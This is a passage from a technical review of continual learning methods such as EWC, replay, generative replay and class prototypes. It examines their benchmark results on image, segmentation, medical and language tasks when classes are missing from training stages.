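Their strongest result is on ImageNet-R, with 200 classes of drawings, cartoons and other unusual images in ten stages of 20. They started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, froze most of it, and trained only the projection matrices in its attention blocks and the output layer. The uniform penalty reached 76.1%, slightly above the 75.5% of CODA-Prompt, a leading method that leaves the pretrained network frozen and learns small additional inputs. Joint training reached 77.1%, and EWC 64.7%.

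Smith and colleagues suggest that the uniform penalty does better than EWC because it pulls the weights towards their pretrained values starting in the first stage, while EWC begins only in the second stage, after measuring the weights' importance on the first. If so, the uniform penalty mainly protects what the network learned in pretraining.

The choice of output layer and the pretraining contributed to the 76.1% along with the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 10.1%, but fine-tuning with the output layer that the prompting methods use scored 48.9% with no penalty. The penalty then added about 27 points. The classes in ImageNet-R are also ImageNet classes, so the pretrained network had already learned to tell photographs of all 200 apart. Much as in the experiments of Mai and colleagues, pretraining had supplied the comparisons that the stages leave out, and the penalty only has to keep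 the resulting features while the network adapts to new styles.

Pretraining isn't sufficient without the change to the outputs, either. EWC still failed on top of the frozen, pretrained features that de Haan and colleagues used. When Smith and colleagues trained from scratch, EWC alone did no better than no protection, whichever loss they used. Their positive results contradict the broad claim that weight penalties are useless when classes are missing, but are consistent with the failures of penalties used alone. In their method, the penalty protects the features while the loss and the output layer deal with the bias towards new classes.

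## Tests of replay and other stored information about earlier classes

Unlike the repairs described so far, replay trains on images of old classes, so it can lower the outputs for new classes on those images. In the simplest form of replay, the learner keeps some images from each stage and mixes them into the batches of later stages.

### What a stored image does to the gradient

Without images of class k, training only lowers that class's logit. On a stored image of class k, the slope of the loss with respect to that logit is pₖ − 1, which is negative, so training raises it. The slope with respect to each new class's logit equals that class's probability, so training lowers the new logits on the same image. Lesort and colleagues showed that this comparison between old and new classes is missing without old images. The downward push also grows as a new logit rises, whereas EWC's quadratic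 penalty barely increases.

In the earlier example, the network sees one new image and one old image with a similarity of 0.8, and only the output weights train. Without replay, the network labels the new image correctly from about step 15 and mislabels the old one from about step 21. If every step uses both images, it labels the new image correctly from about step 22 and never mislabels the old one. For the old image, the correct class's lead over class 3 falls from 2 to about 0.75, then recovers.

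Suppose a second image of class 1 starts with the same logits but is not in the memory, and its similarity is 0.5 to the stored image and 0.8 to the new one. The network mislabels it from about step 28, and the error grows with every later step. Replay protects the images it stores, but it protects other images only to the extent that they resemble the stored ones.

### A few old images among many new ones

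In every stage, training matches the network's average probability for a class to that class's share of the images, which is small for old classes when the memory is small. Masana and colleagues split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten stages and kept 2,000 old images in total. In the last stage, each of the 90 old classes had about 22 stored images and each of the ten new classes had about 450, so 90% of the classes supplied 31% of the images.

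If batches come from the combined pool, as they do in most methods, each new class is about 20 times as common in training as each old class. A network that fits this mixture therefore adds about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20) to a new class's logit relative to an old one's. If an image's features favour an old class by five to one, that class has a logit advantage of only 1.6, so the network assigns the image to the new class. The classes are equally common at test time, so the extra 3 biases predictions toward new classes.

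Weighting the loss removes the imbalance between old and new classes. In stage N, van de Ven and Tolias give the new images a weight of 1/N and the replayed images a weight of 1 − 1/N. With 100 classes split into ten equal stages, the 90 old classes share 0.9 of the weight in the last stage and the ten new ones share 0.1, so every class has equal weight. Other methods end each stage with a short round of training on equal numbers of images per class, or correct the outputs afterwards, as BiC does. When Masana and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into five stages, adding the balanced round raised accuracy from 40.9% to 47.6%, compared with plain fine-tuning on the same stored images.

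Giving the stored images more weight doesn't make them more varied. The network soon fits the few it has almost perfectly. The gradients of their loss then shrink towards zero, and replaying them no longer prevents the network from forgetting the rest of their class. Zhuo, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay*, identify this overfitting as the main risk of replay with a small memory.

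### How many images are enough

Fine-tuning with stored images is a strong baseline. On ten-stage CIFAR-100, Masana and colleagues found that storing 2,000 images raised its final accuracy from 10.1% to 37.9%. With the same stored images, adding a consolidation penalty lowered accuracy to 28.1% for EWC and 18.9% for memory aware synapses. Adding Learning without Forgetting, which uses targets from a saved copy of the network, gave 30.8%. The penalties did not lower accuracy in every sequence, and did better in some, including one with a large first stage and one consisting entirely of faces.

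Each extra stored image helps less than the one before. For BiC, going from 10 to 20 stored images per class added 6.2 points, and going from 20 to 40 added 4.8. BiC and two other methods came close to joint training only when they stored 160 of the 500 images in each class. With fewer than five stored images per class, three of the replay methods did worse than a network that stored nothing and froze its old output weights.

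Results also depend on which images are stored. After ten stages, BiC scored 42.9% when the stored images were chosen so that their average features matched the class average, and 39.9% when they were picked at random. Choosing the images closest to the decision boundary gave 25.3%; a few borderline images represent a class poorly.

DER++ (Dark Experience Replay++) is a common benchmark for replay with a very small memory. Along with each stored image x and its label y, it keeps the logits z that the network gave the image when it entered the memory. Its loss has three parts:

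L = cross-entropy on new images + cross-entropy on stored images + α · average of ‖f(x) − z‖² over stored images

Here f(x) is the current network's logits and α sets the weight of the last term. Matching logits fixes both their overall level and the differences between them, while matching a softmax over the old classes fixes only the differences. The memory is a random sample in which every image seen so far is equally likely to be included, so the number of stored images per class falls as classes accumulate.

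Zhuo and colleagues compared DER++ with plain replay, which lacks the third term, and with their own method, Strong Experience Replay (SER). SER adds a fourth term that makes the network match its previous version's logits on the new images, much as Learning without Forgetting matches probabilities. They trained an 18-layer network from scratch with each method. The table gives final accuracy in per cent without a stage label, for memories of 200 and 500 images. CIFAR-10 had five stages and the other two datasets had ten.

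| Dataset | Stored images per class | Plain replay | DER++ | SER | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 44.8 | 64.9 | 69.9 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 75.7 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 14.2 | 21.8 | 35.3 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 21.5 | 36.2 | 45.2 | 70.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2.5 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 33.2 | 60.0 |

With one image per class on Tiny-ImageNet, plain replay is barely better than fine-tuning, which scored 7.9%. SER's advantage is largest there, probably because it can use 10,000 new images per stage, as well as the 200 old ones, to preserve the old network's behaviour. Zhuo and colleagues tuned the weights of the extra terms separately for each dataset, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

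More recent results for DER++ are similar. With 200 stored images, de Haan and colleagues measured 71.1% on split MNIST, 62.3% on split CIFAR-10 and 10.5% on split Tiny-ImageNet. Joint training scored 98.2%, 92.2% and 60.0%. Replay beat their own method, which stores no images, by about 20 points on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10, but by less than 2 on Tiny-ImageNet, where 200 images is one per class. Even with the stage label, DER++ reached only 39.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, so a single example per class does not preserve the distinctions within a stage either.

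The gap to joint training on the last two datasets is uncertain. De Haan and colleagues trained small networks on top of a frozen pretrained encoder, but their joint-training scores match, to the first decimal place, those that Zhuo and colleagues list for a network trained from scratch. If the scores do come from a network trained from scratch, the comparison mixes two kinds of network, and the 92.2% is not evidence that the frozen features can separate all ten classes.

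Accuracy does not depend only on the number of stored images per class. Masana and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 people's faces in 25 stages, with 5,000 stored images, or five per person by the end. Fine-tuning with those images reached 68.8%, and the best method reached 73.0%. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, also in 25 stages but with 20 stored images per class, the best method reached only 32.4%. Faces are far more alike than ImageNet's objects, so the features learned in early stages were probably more useful in later ones.

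### Generated replay

A learner that is not allowed to keep old images can try to generate replacements. In *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2018) trained a variational autoencoder alongside the classifier. This second network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. After training, the half that rebuilds images can turn random lists into new images that resemble the training data.

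At the end of each stage, the method saves a copy of the classifier and the generator. In the next stage, each training step uses 128 new images and 128 images from the saved generator. The saved classifier labels the generated images, either with its single most likely class or with a probability for every old class. In both versions the target for every new class is zero, so the generated images supply the missing comparison between images of old classes and the outputs for new classes. The generator trains on the same mixture because it would otherwise forget the old classes.

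Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) compared methods on class-incremental split MNIST. Generated replay reached 90.8% accuracy with single labels and 91.8% with probabilities as labels. iCaRL, which stored 2,000 real images, reached 94.6%, while EWC reached 20.0% and joint training 97.9%. On the 100-class version of permuted MNIST, generated replay with probabilities scored 96.4%, compared with 94.9% for iCaRL and 97.6% for joint training.

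Replay reduces several kinds of forgetting at once, so these results don't prove that missing comparisons between classes from different stages were the only problem. Generated images also protect the features and the distinctions within each stage. On the even-or-odd version of split MNIST, where every stage covers both outputs, generated replay raised accuracy to between 95.7% and 96.8%, against 64.0% for EWC.

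The generator used for replay can itself forget, and critics object that the method only moves the forgetting there from the classifier. Over ten stages of permuted MNIST, the generated images of the first stage, which should have been ordinary digits, became visibly poor, but the classifier retained what it had learned in that stage. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that labelling the generated images with probabilities makes the method more tolerant of bad images, and that fairly few images per stage can be enough because each stage starts from a network already trained on the earlier ones.

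Training with a generator also took roughly twice as long as with synaptic intelligence. Building the generator into the classifier, by adding backward connections from its last hidden layer, nearly halved the time in most of the experiments and changed accuracy by less than a point. Generating harder images is a more serious problem. Van de Ven and Tolias stress that digits are easy to generate, and in 2023 Zhuo and colleagues still described generators as slow to train and sometimes unsatisfactory on complex datasets.

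### Keeping a summary of each class

Generating features is easier than generating images. If a pretrained network is frozen, its features for an old class don't change, so a short statistical description of them remains valid in every later stage.

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning*, divide each class's features into several clusters and store each cluster's average and the variance of each feature. In later stages, the method draws random feature vectors using these averages and variances, then trains a small adapter and the output layer on them and the features of real new images. Several clusters describe a class better than one if, for instance, its images show different poses. The variances ignore correlations between features, so the random vectors only roughly resemble real ones.

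On CIFAR-100, the method finished at 31.6% accuracy with five classes per stage, 37.1% with ten and 43.1% with twenty. Fine-tuning scored 4.6%, 9.1% and 17.0%, about what a network gets by recognising only the last stage's classes. The 37.1% is close to the 37.9% that Masana and colleagues got by fine-tuning an unpretrained network with 2,000 stored images, so the statistics seem to work about as well as stored images, though pretraining gave the method's network an advantage. Both results are far below the 70% that joint training reaches from scratch.

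A simpler approach replaces the trained output layer with the average feature vector of each class and assigns an image to the class whose average is most similar to the image's features. Training on new classes then can't lower an old class's score through the softmax, because the classes no longer share one. An image from an old class can still be closer to a new class's average if the features don't separate the two classes well.

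Frozen features may not suit the new classes, however, and adapting them makes the old averages obsolete. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated subspace alignment with drift compensation for parameter-efficient Class-Incremental Learning*, add a small trainable adapter to a frozen transformer for each stage. To estimate where the old averages would lie in the newest adapter's feature space, they use the new classes, whose images can pass through both the old and the new adapters. They fit a linear map W that takes the new classes' averages from the old space, P_old, to the new one, P_new:

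W = (P_oldᵀ P_old + λI)⁻¹ P_oldᵀ P_new

Here λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The same map is then applied to the averages of the old classes.

The map is weak because so few points determine it. With ten new classes and 768 features, the formula can only return combinations of the ten new averages, so it places every old class somewhere among the new ones. Gu and colleagues note that the calculation becomes unstable when there are few new classes. The constant λ fixes the instability, but the formula still can't produce directions outside the span of those ten averages.

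Among methods that use no old data, Smith and colleagues' uniform penalty came closest to joint training, within a point on ImageNet-R. But it also started from a pretrained network, which had already learned from photographs of all those classes.

### What the perfect-memory theorem says

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, prove what sounds like a general law behind these results, that a learner must keep its old examples. In their model, a learner carries its weights from one stage to the next, along with any additional information, such as Fisher values, stored images or a generator. Weights are acceptable on a dataset if they meet a yes-or-no criterion, for example that the average loss is below a threshold. A learner is optimal if, after every stage of every permitted sequence, its weights are acceptable on all the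 stages so far.

Suppose the model has a single weight. The first stage accepts any value from 0 to 10 and the second any value from 4 to 12, so the values from 4 to 10 satisfy both. A learner that stores only the value 5 is correct after two stages. If the third stage accepts only values from 9 to 20, the weight must change, and the learner needs a record that 9.5 satisfies both earlier stages and 11 does not. Because the learner can't predict the third stage, it has to store the whole range from 4 to 10.

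Knoblauch and colleagues group together weight settings that no permitted dataset could tell apart. In their theorem, a learner has "perfect memory" if its weights and stored information are enough to reconstruct at least one member of every group still acceptable on all past stages. In the example, the two numbers 4 and 10 are a perfect memory, however many training examples produced them. The theorem therefore requires enough information to tell which weight settings are still acceptable, and storing examples is one way to keep that information.

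The theorem also requires that the set the learner reconstructs contain only acceptable settings and never grow. The permitted datasets must be varied enough that some sequence of them could narrow the choice down to any single group. Knoblauch and colleagues expect datasets to be this varied in practice unless they are severely restricted. An engineer who knows something about future stages may be able to restrict them that much, and the learner then needs to remember less.

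Knoblauch and colleagues' other main theorem is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. It applies if the possible sets of acceptable weights include all polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. Their example is a linear model whose error on every prediction must stay within a fixed limit. This example is puzzling, because a learner that kept all its old examples could find such weights by linear programming, which computers do efficiently.

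Knoblauch and colleagues argue that their results explain why replay beats weight penalties. In their account, a penalty makes a strong assumption about the shape of the region of solutions that work for both old and new stages, and that assumption is usually wrong. This fits the evidence, but their theorem applies whether a stage covers all the classes or only some. It covers permuted MNIST, where EWC works well, as much as split MNIST, where EWC fails. It concerns worst-case guarantees and can't explain why missing classes in particular cause the collapse.

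### Privacy and storage

Many researchers avoid replay for practical reasons. Masana and colleagues give the examples of robots with little storage and hospitals that the law may forbid to keep patient records for long. They also point to the energy needed to retrain a large model whenever new data arrive.

The storage objection to replay is weaker for small images. Two thousand uncompressed CIFAR images take about 6 megabytes, while online EWC stores an old value and an importance for every weight, or about 90 megabytes for an 18-layer network with 11 million weights. Larger images can take more storage than online EWC, since 20 uncompressed images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes take about 3 gigabytes at the usual resolution. The energy objection applies mainly to retraining on all the earlier data. Van de Ven and Tolias replay the same number of images per step however many stages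 have passed, so the computation per stage does not grow.

Privacy is a harder objection to replay, because a rule against keeping patients' scans forbids keeping even twenty of them. One alternative is to use unrelated public images instead of the old ones. Masana and colleagues tested a method that does this with images from 300 ImageNet classes. It scored 25.9% on ten-stage CIFAR-100, below the 30.2% that Learning without Forgetting reached without extra images.

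Storing generators or class averages instead of original images may satisfy a rule about storing raw data, but both are still computed from personal data. In the face-recognition test, each class is one person, so a class's average feature vector describes that person's face and is used to recognise them.

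## Evidence from segmentation, medical imaging and multimodal models

In most tests with missing classes, each image has one label, so a class with no labels in a training stage has no images in that stage either. In applied problems, unlabelled classes often do appear in the images. A street photograph labelled only for traffic signs still shows roads and cars, and a heart scan on which a doctor traced one chamber still shows the others. Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, makes it possible to distinguish unlabelled classes from absent ones.

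### Street scenes

In *Continual Learning for Class- and Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, Kalb, Roschani and colleagues (2022) split the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of daytime city street scenes, into three groups, one for each training stage. Each stage has labels only for its own group. Classes from earlier groups can still appear in later images as unlabelled pixels, but Kalb and colleagues chose the images so that trucks, buses and motorcycles, three of the five classes in the second group, appear only in the second stage.

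The table gives average intersection over union in per cent. This is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover. If the network marks 100 pixels as bus, the real bus covers 100, and 50 of them coincide, the score is 50/150, or 33%. The scores for each group ignore the classes of the other two, much as if the network had been given a stage label. All 19 classes were also scored together at the end.

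| Method | Second group, after stage two | Second group, after stage three | All 19 classes, after stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 58.1 | 12.0 | 16.1 |
| EWC | 58.9 | 33.6 | 25.2 |
| Memory aware synapses | 60.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 |
| Uniform penalty | 49.5 | 48.4 | 39.8 |
| Frozen encoder | 49.0 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Replay of 32 images | 59.2 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 68.3 | 38.1 | 53.9 |
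| Learning without Forgetting, unlabelled pixels only | 69.8 | 42.3 | 56.6 |
| Joint training | – | 76.2 | 68.7 |

EWC and memory aware synapses beat fine-tuning but scored well below a network whose encoder (the part that extracts features) stayed frozen after the first stage. But freezing the encoder hurt performance on the third group, where that network scored 64.8%, compared with 79.3% for EWC.

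The group scores also don't measure confusion between groups. The network with the frozen encoder scored 79.2%, 49.0% and 64.8% on the three groups. Since the second group has five classes, the average over all 19 would be at least 60% if the network never confused classes from different groups. It was 39.6%, a loss of at least 20 points. The same calculation gives a loss of 12 to 15 points for the better version of Learning without Forgetting and 11 to 13 for joint training. Choosing among more classes is harder for any network, but distillation, the use of a saved copy in Learning without Forgetting, removed most of the confusion beyond that of joint training.

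Distillation works here because old classes reappear in later images. When an unlabelled car appears, the saved copy of the network labels its pixels as car, and the current network is trained to match those labels. The new images supply real examples of old classes, much as replay would, but without stored images. With the better version, the score for the first group hardly changed during the third stage, from 78.3% to 78.1%, while the second group fell from 69.8% to 42.3%. If the two classes in the second group that can reappear kept their scores, the three that cannot lost an average of about 46 points.

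The first group's classes reappeared in later images, but that was not enough to preserve them without the saved copy of the earlier model. Fine-tuning used the same images and ended at 32.8% on this group, because the ordinary loss skips unlabeled pixels. A small memory did little for the second group, whose classes did not reappear, since adding 32 stored images to the better version of distillation raised that group's final score by only one point.

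Kalb and colleagues also trained a network on BDD100k, which includes night driving, motorways and bad weather, and then on Cityscapes. Both datasets have the same classes and labelling policy, and similar class frequencies. After the second stage, EWC scored 34.4% on BDD100k and fine-tuning 31.1%, against 53.9% for joint training. So EWC barely helped even when each stage covered every class, as on the even-or-odd digits. Replaying 32 images did better, at 42.8%, and learned Cityscapes as well as fine-tuning did. Distillation lost its advantage because the saved copy's predictions now contradicted the new labels on the same pixels.

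All of these figures come from a small network with 1.2 million weights. When the classes stayed the same across the sequence, plain fine-tuning left this network 23 points below joint training on the old dataset, but left a network with 39 million weights only about 7 points below. Kalb and colleagues tested the missing classes only on the small network, so a larger one might forget less there too.

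### Heart ultrasound

In *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation*, Ullah, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a network on three heart ultrasound datasets in sequence. The first two, CAMUS and CardiacNet, have labels for the left ventricle, the surrounding muscle (myocardium) and the left atrium. The third, EchoNet-Dynamic, has labels only for the left ventricle.

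For the third collection, Ullah and colleagues used a loss that only separates the ventricle from everything else. Treating every unlabelled pixel as background would have taught the network that the atrium is background. Their loss avoids giving the other two structures wrong labels, but it doesn't give them correct ones.

The table gives final Dice scores averaged over three runs. Dice is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas, so the bus in the earlier example would score 0.5. The replay methods stored 1,800 images.

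| Method | CAMUS (first) | CardiacNet (second) | EchoNet-Dynamic (third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Replay | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Replay in the style of iCaRL | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Method of Ullah and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Joint training | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

EWC and Learning without Forgetting both did badly on CardiacNet, but for different reasons. Neither method acts during the first stage, so both networks had the same CAMUS score after it, probably about 0.89. The forgetting that Ullah and colleagues report then implies that the network trained with EWC scored about 0.84 on CardiacNet just after training on it and lost most of that in the third stage. The network trained with Learning without Forgetting reached only about 0.14, so it hardly learned CardiacNet.

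Missing labels can't be the whole cause of the loss under EWC, because the source of the images changed at the same time. If EWC's 0.20 on CardiacNet is the plain average of the three structures, the ventricle scored at most 0.59 there, even though every stage had labels for it. In the example images, the ventricle was usually preserved better than the other two structures, as one would expect if missing labels added to the loss, but the scores aren't broken down by structure. Ullah and colleagues also list only one EWC strength, λ = 20, so EWC might have kept more with better tuning.

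Replay worked much better because the stored images came with labels for all three structures. The choice of stored images also mattered a great deal, since the iCaRL-style version retained CAMUS but forgot CardiacNet. Ullah and colleagues reserve a share of the memory for each dataset and add a loss on the myocardium and atrium in the stored images. Removing that loss lowered the average score only from 0.872 to 0.867, so most of the improvement came from ordinary replay.

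### Scanners and hospitals

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion*, trained a 50-layer network to sort mammograms into the four categories of breast density that radiologists use, from fatty to extremely dense. In one experiment, the network learned images from one make of scanner and then from another. In the other, it learned images from a trial at 33 institutions and then from a single hospital. The four categories stayed the same throughout, and even the smallest dataset has 8,603 images from 1,856 patients, so every category almost certainly had examples in both stages.

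Cohen's kappa measured agreement with the radiologists, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Joint training reached a kappa of 0.67 to 0.69 on each dataset. Fine-tuning on the second dataset sharply reduced agreement on the first, and EWC alone did not prevent this.

Much of the trouble came from the batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the signals inside the network and divide them by a standard deviation. At test time they use running averages collected during training, and fine-tuning replaces the old scanner's averages with the new one's. The network then rescales the signals from the old scanner's images wrongly. Gradient descent doesn't train these averages, so EWC's penalty doesn't keep them from changing.

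Gupta and colleagues kept the original averages during the second stage and at test time. With EWC added, kappa was 0.60 on the old scanner and 0.67 on the new one. On the hospital data, it was 0.66 for the original institutions and 0.62 for the new hospital. EWC's success here fits the laboratory pattern for complete coverage, but it depended on keeping the original averages, which is unrelated to the importance of weights. Synaptic intelligence failed on the same hospital data, with a kappa of −0.05 on the original institutions, and tuning its strength didn't help.

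EWC's success also depended on λ. Gupta and colleagues found the best values, 0.005 for the scanners and 1 for the hospitals, by checking agreement on old and new images together. With λ at 100,000, the network kept a kappa of 0.67 on the original institutions but reached only 0.23 at the new hospital.

Normalisation doesn't explain the collapse on street scenes, because when Kalb and colleagues fine-tuned with the normalisation layers frozen after the first stage, the score on the second group of classes still fell from 58.1% to 12.0%.

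Gupta and colleagues point out that a hospital or manufacturer that fine-tunes an approved model may leave it unable to meet the standard it passed on the original test set, which is a problem for regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Their experiments, like those on street scenes and heart scans, used research datasets that the experimenters arranged into stages and did not follow a system in use, so they can't show how often a real update leaves out a class or how soon anyone would notice. If an engineer tests the updated model only on data from the new site, and that data lacks a class, the test won't reveal any loss of accuracy on that class.

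### One network, four kinds of question

Liu and Chang also tested EWC on a pretrained network that reads an image and a text together. They followed Srinivasan, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *CLiMB*, a benchmark in which the network learns four datasets in turn:

- VQAv2 has questions about pictures, with 3,129 possible answers.
- NLVR2 has statements about pairs of photographs, which are true or false.
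- SNLI-VE asks whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither.
- VCR has questions that need common sense, with four answers to choose from.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. EWC-DR, Liu and Chang's version of EWC, reverses the logits when it calculates importance. EWC and EWC-DR learned each new dataset equally well, to within 0.2 points.

| Dataset | EWC: just after learning it | EWC: after all four | EWC-DR: after all four | Forgetting score: EWC | Forgetting score: EWC-DR |
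|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 67.9 | 18.7 | 33.6 | 72.5 | 50.4 |
| NLVR2 | 72.9 | 52.1 | 66.5 | 90.7 | 27.5 |
| SNLI-VE | 74.6 | 41.8 | 50.9 | 79.4 | 57.5 |
| VCR | 59.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 | – | – |

The forgetting score is the share of above-chance accuracy that the network has lost. NLVR2 consists of true-or-false statements, so guessing gets half of them right. The network's accuracy there fell by only 21 points, from 22.9 points above chance to 2.1, which is a forgetting score of 90.7%. On VQAv2, accuracy fell by 49 points, but the forgetting score is lower.

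As with missing classes, no later dataset has examples for the outputs of an earlier one. But Srinivasan and colleagues give each dataset its own output layer and test each question with the layer for its dataset, which makes this task-incremental learning. Answers to VCR questions never compete with "true" or "false", so the damage must be in the encoder that the datasets share. Liu and Chang's results suggest that their version of EWC protects shared features better, but the results are not evidence about the bias towards new classes. Part of the gain may come from a stronger penalty, as it may have in their image tests.

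The separate output layers also allow a remedy that is unavailable in class-incremental learning. Srinivasan and colleagues froze the pretrained encoder and added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each dataset. The network forgot nothing and reached 61.2% on VCR, about the same as a network fine-tuned on VCR alone. With the encoder frozen and no adapters, it reached only 41.9%. But choosing the right adapter requires knowing which dataset a question comes from.

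### Language models

In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 language models on four text datasets in turn, each with its own labels. The models learned to identify the type of thing a text describes, then whether a product review is positive, then the topic of a question, and finally the topic of a news story.

Their method stores no old examples. At intervals during a stage, it moves every weight part of the way back to its value at the start of the stage:

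w ← βa + (1 − β)w

Here a is the starting value and β sets how far the weight moves. With β at 0.5, the weight moves halfway back to a, and training continues from there. Kleiman and colleagues show that each step is the exact solution of a quadratic penalty that pulls all the weights equally, so the method is closely related to the uniform penalty.

The method was about as accurate as replay. The 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model finished with an average accuracy of 79.9%, against 78.6% with replay, and the 1.7-billion-weight model finished at 78.4%, against 78.8%. Image classifiers with missing classes matched replay in this way only if they started from a pretrained network and their outputs were also changed. Qwen3 also starts with broad pretraining, and its four datasets cover different tasks, so labels from different stages hardly compete. For example, a news topic is not a plausible answer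 to whether a review is positive.

In a second experiment, the smaller model learned mathematics and then law. With a strong pull towards the old weights, its accuracy in mathematics ended 0.4 points below where it started, while its accuracy in law rose by about 46 points. Evidently, pulling all weights equally towards their old values can protect old skills in a pretrained language model when the new material doesn't compete for the same answers.

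*ICARE* (Duong, Tran and Tran, 2026) is closer to the problem of missing classes. It describes a news classifier that must learn topics absent from its original training data, such as cryptocurrency. The method stores about 5% of the earlier examples and adds distillation and pruning, so its reduction in forgetting doesn't show how well a penalty would work without old data.

A direct test would keep one shared set of labels and fine-tune on only some of them. The home-assistant experiment by Suresh and colleagues is the closest to this, and even with its best method, the model lost most of what it had learned in earlier stages.
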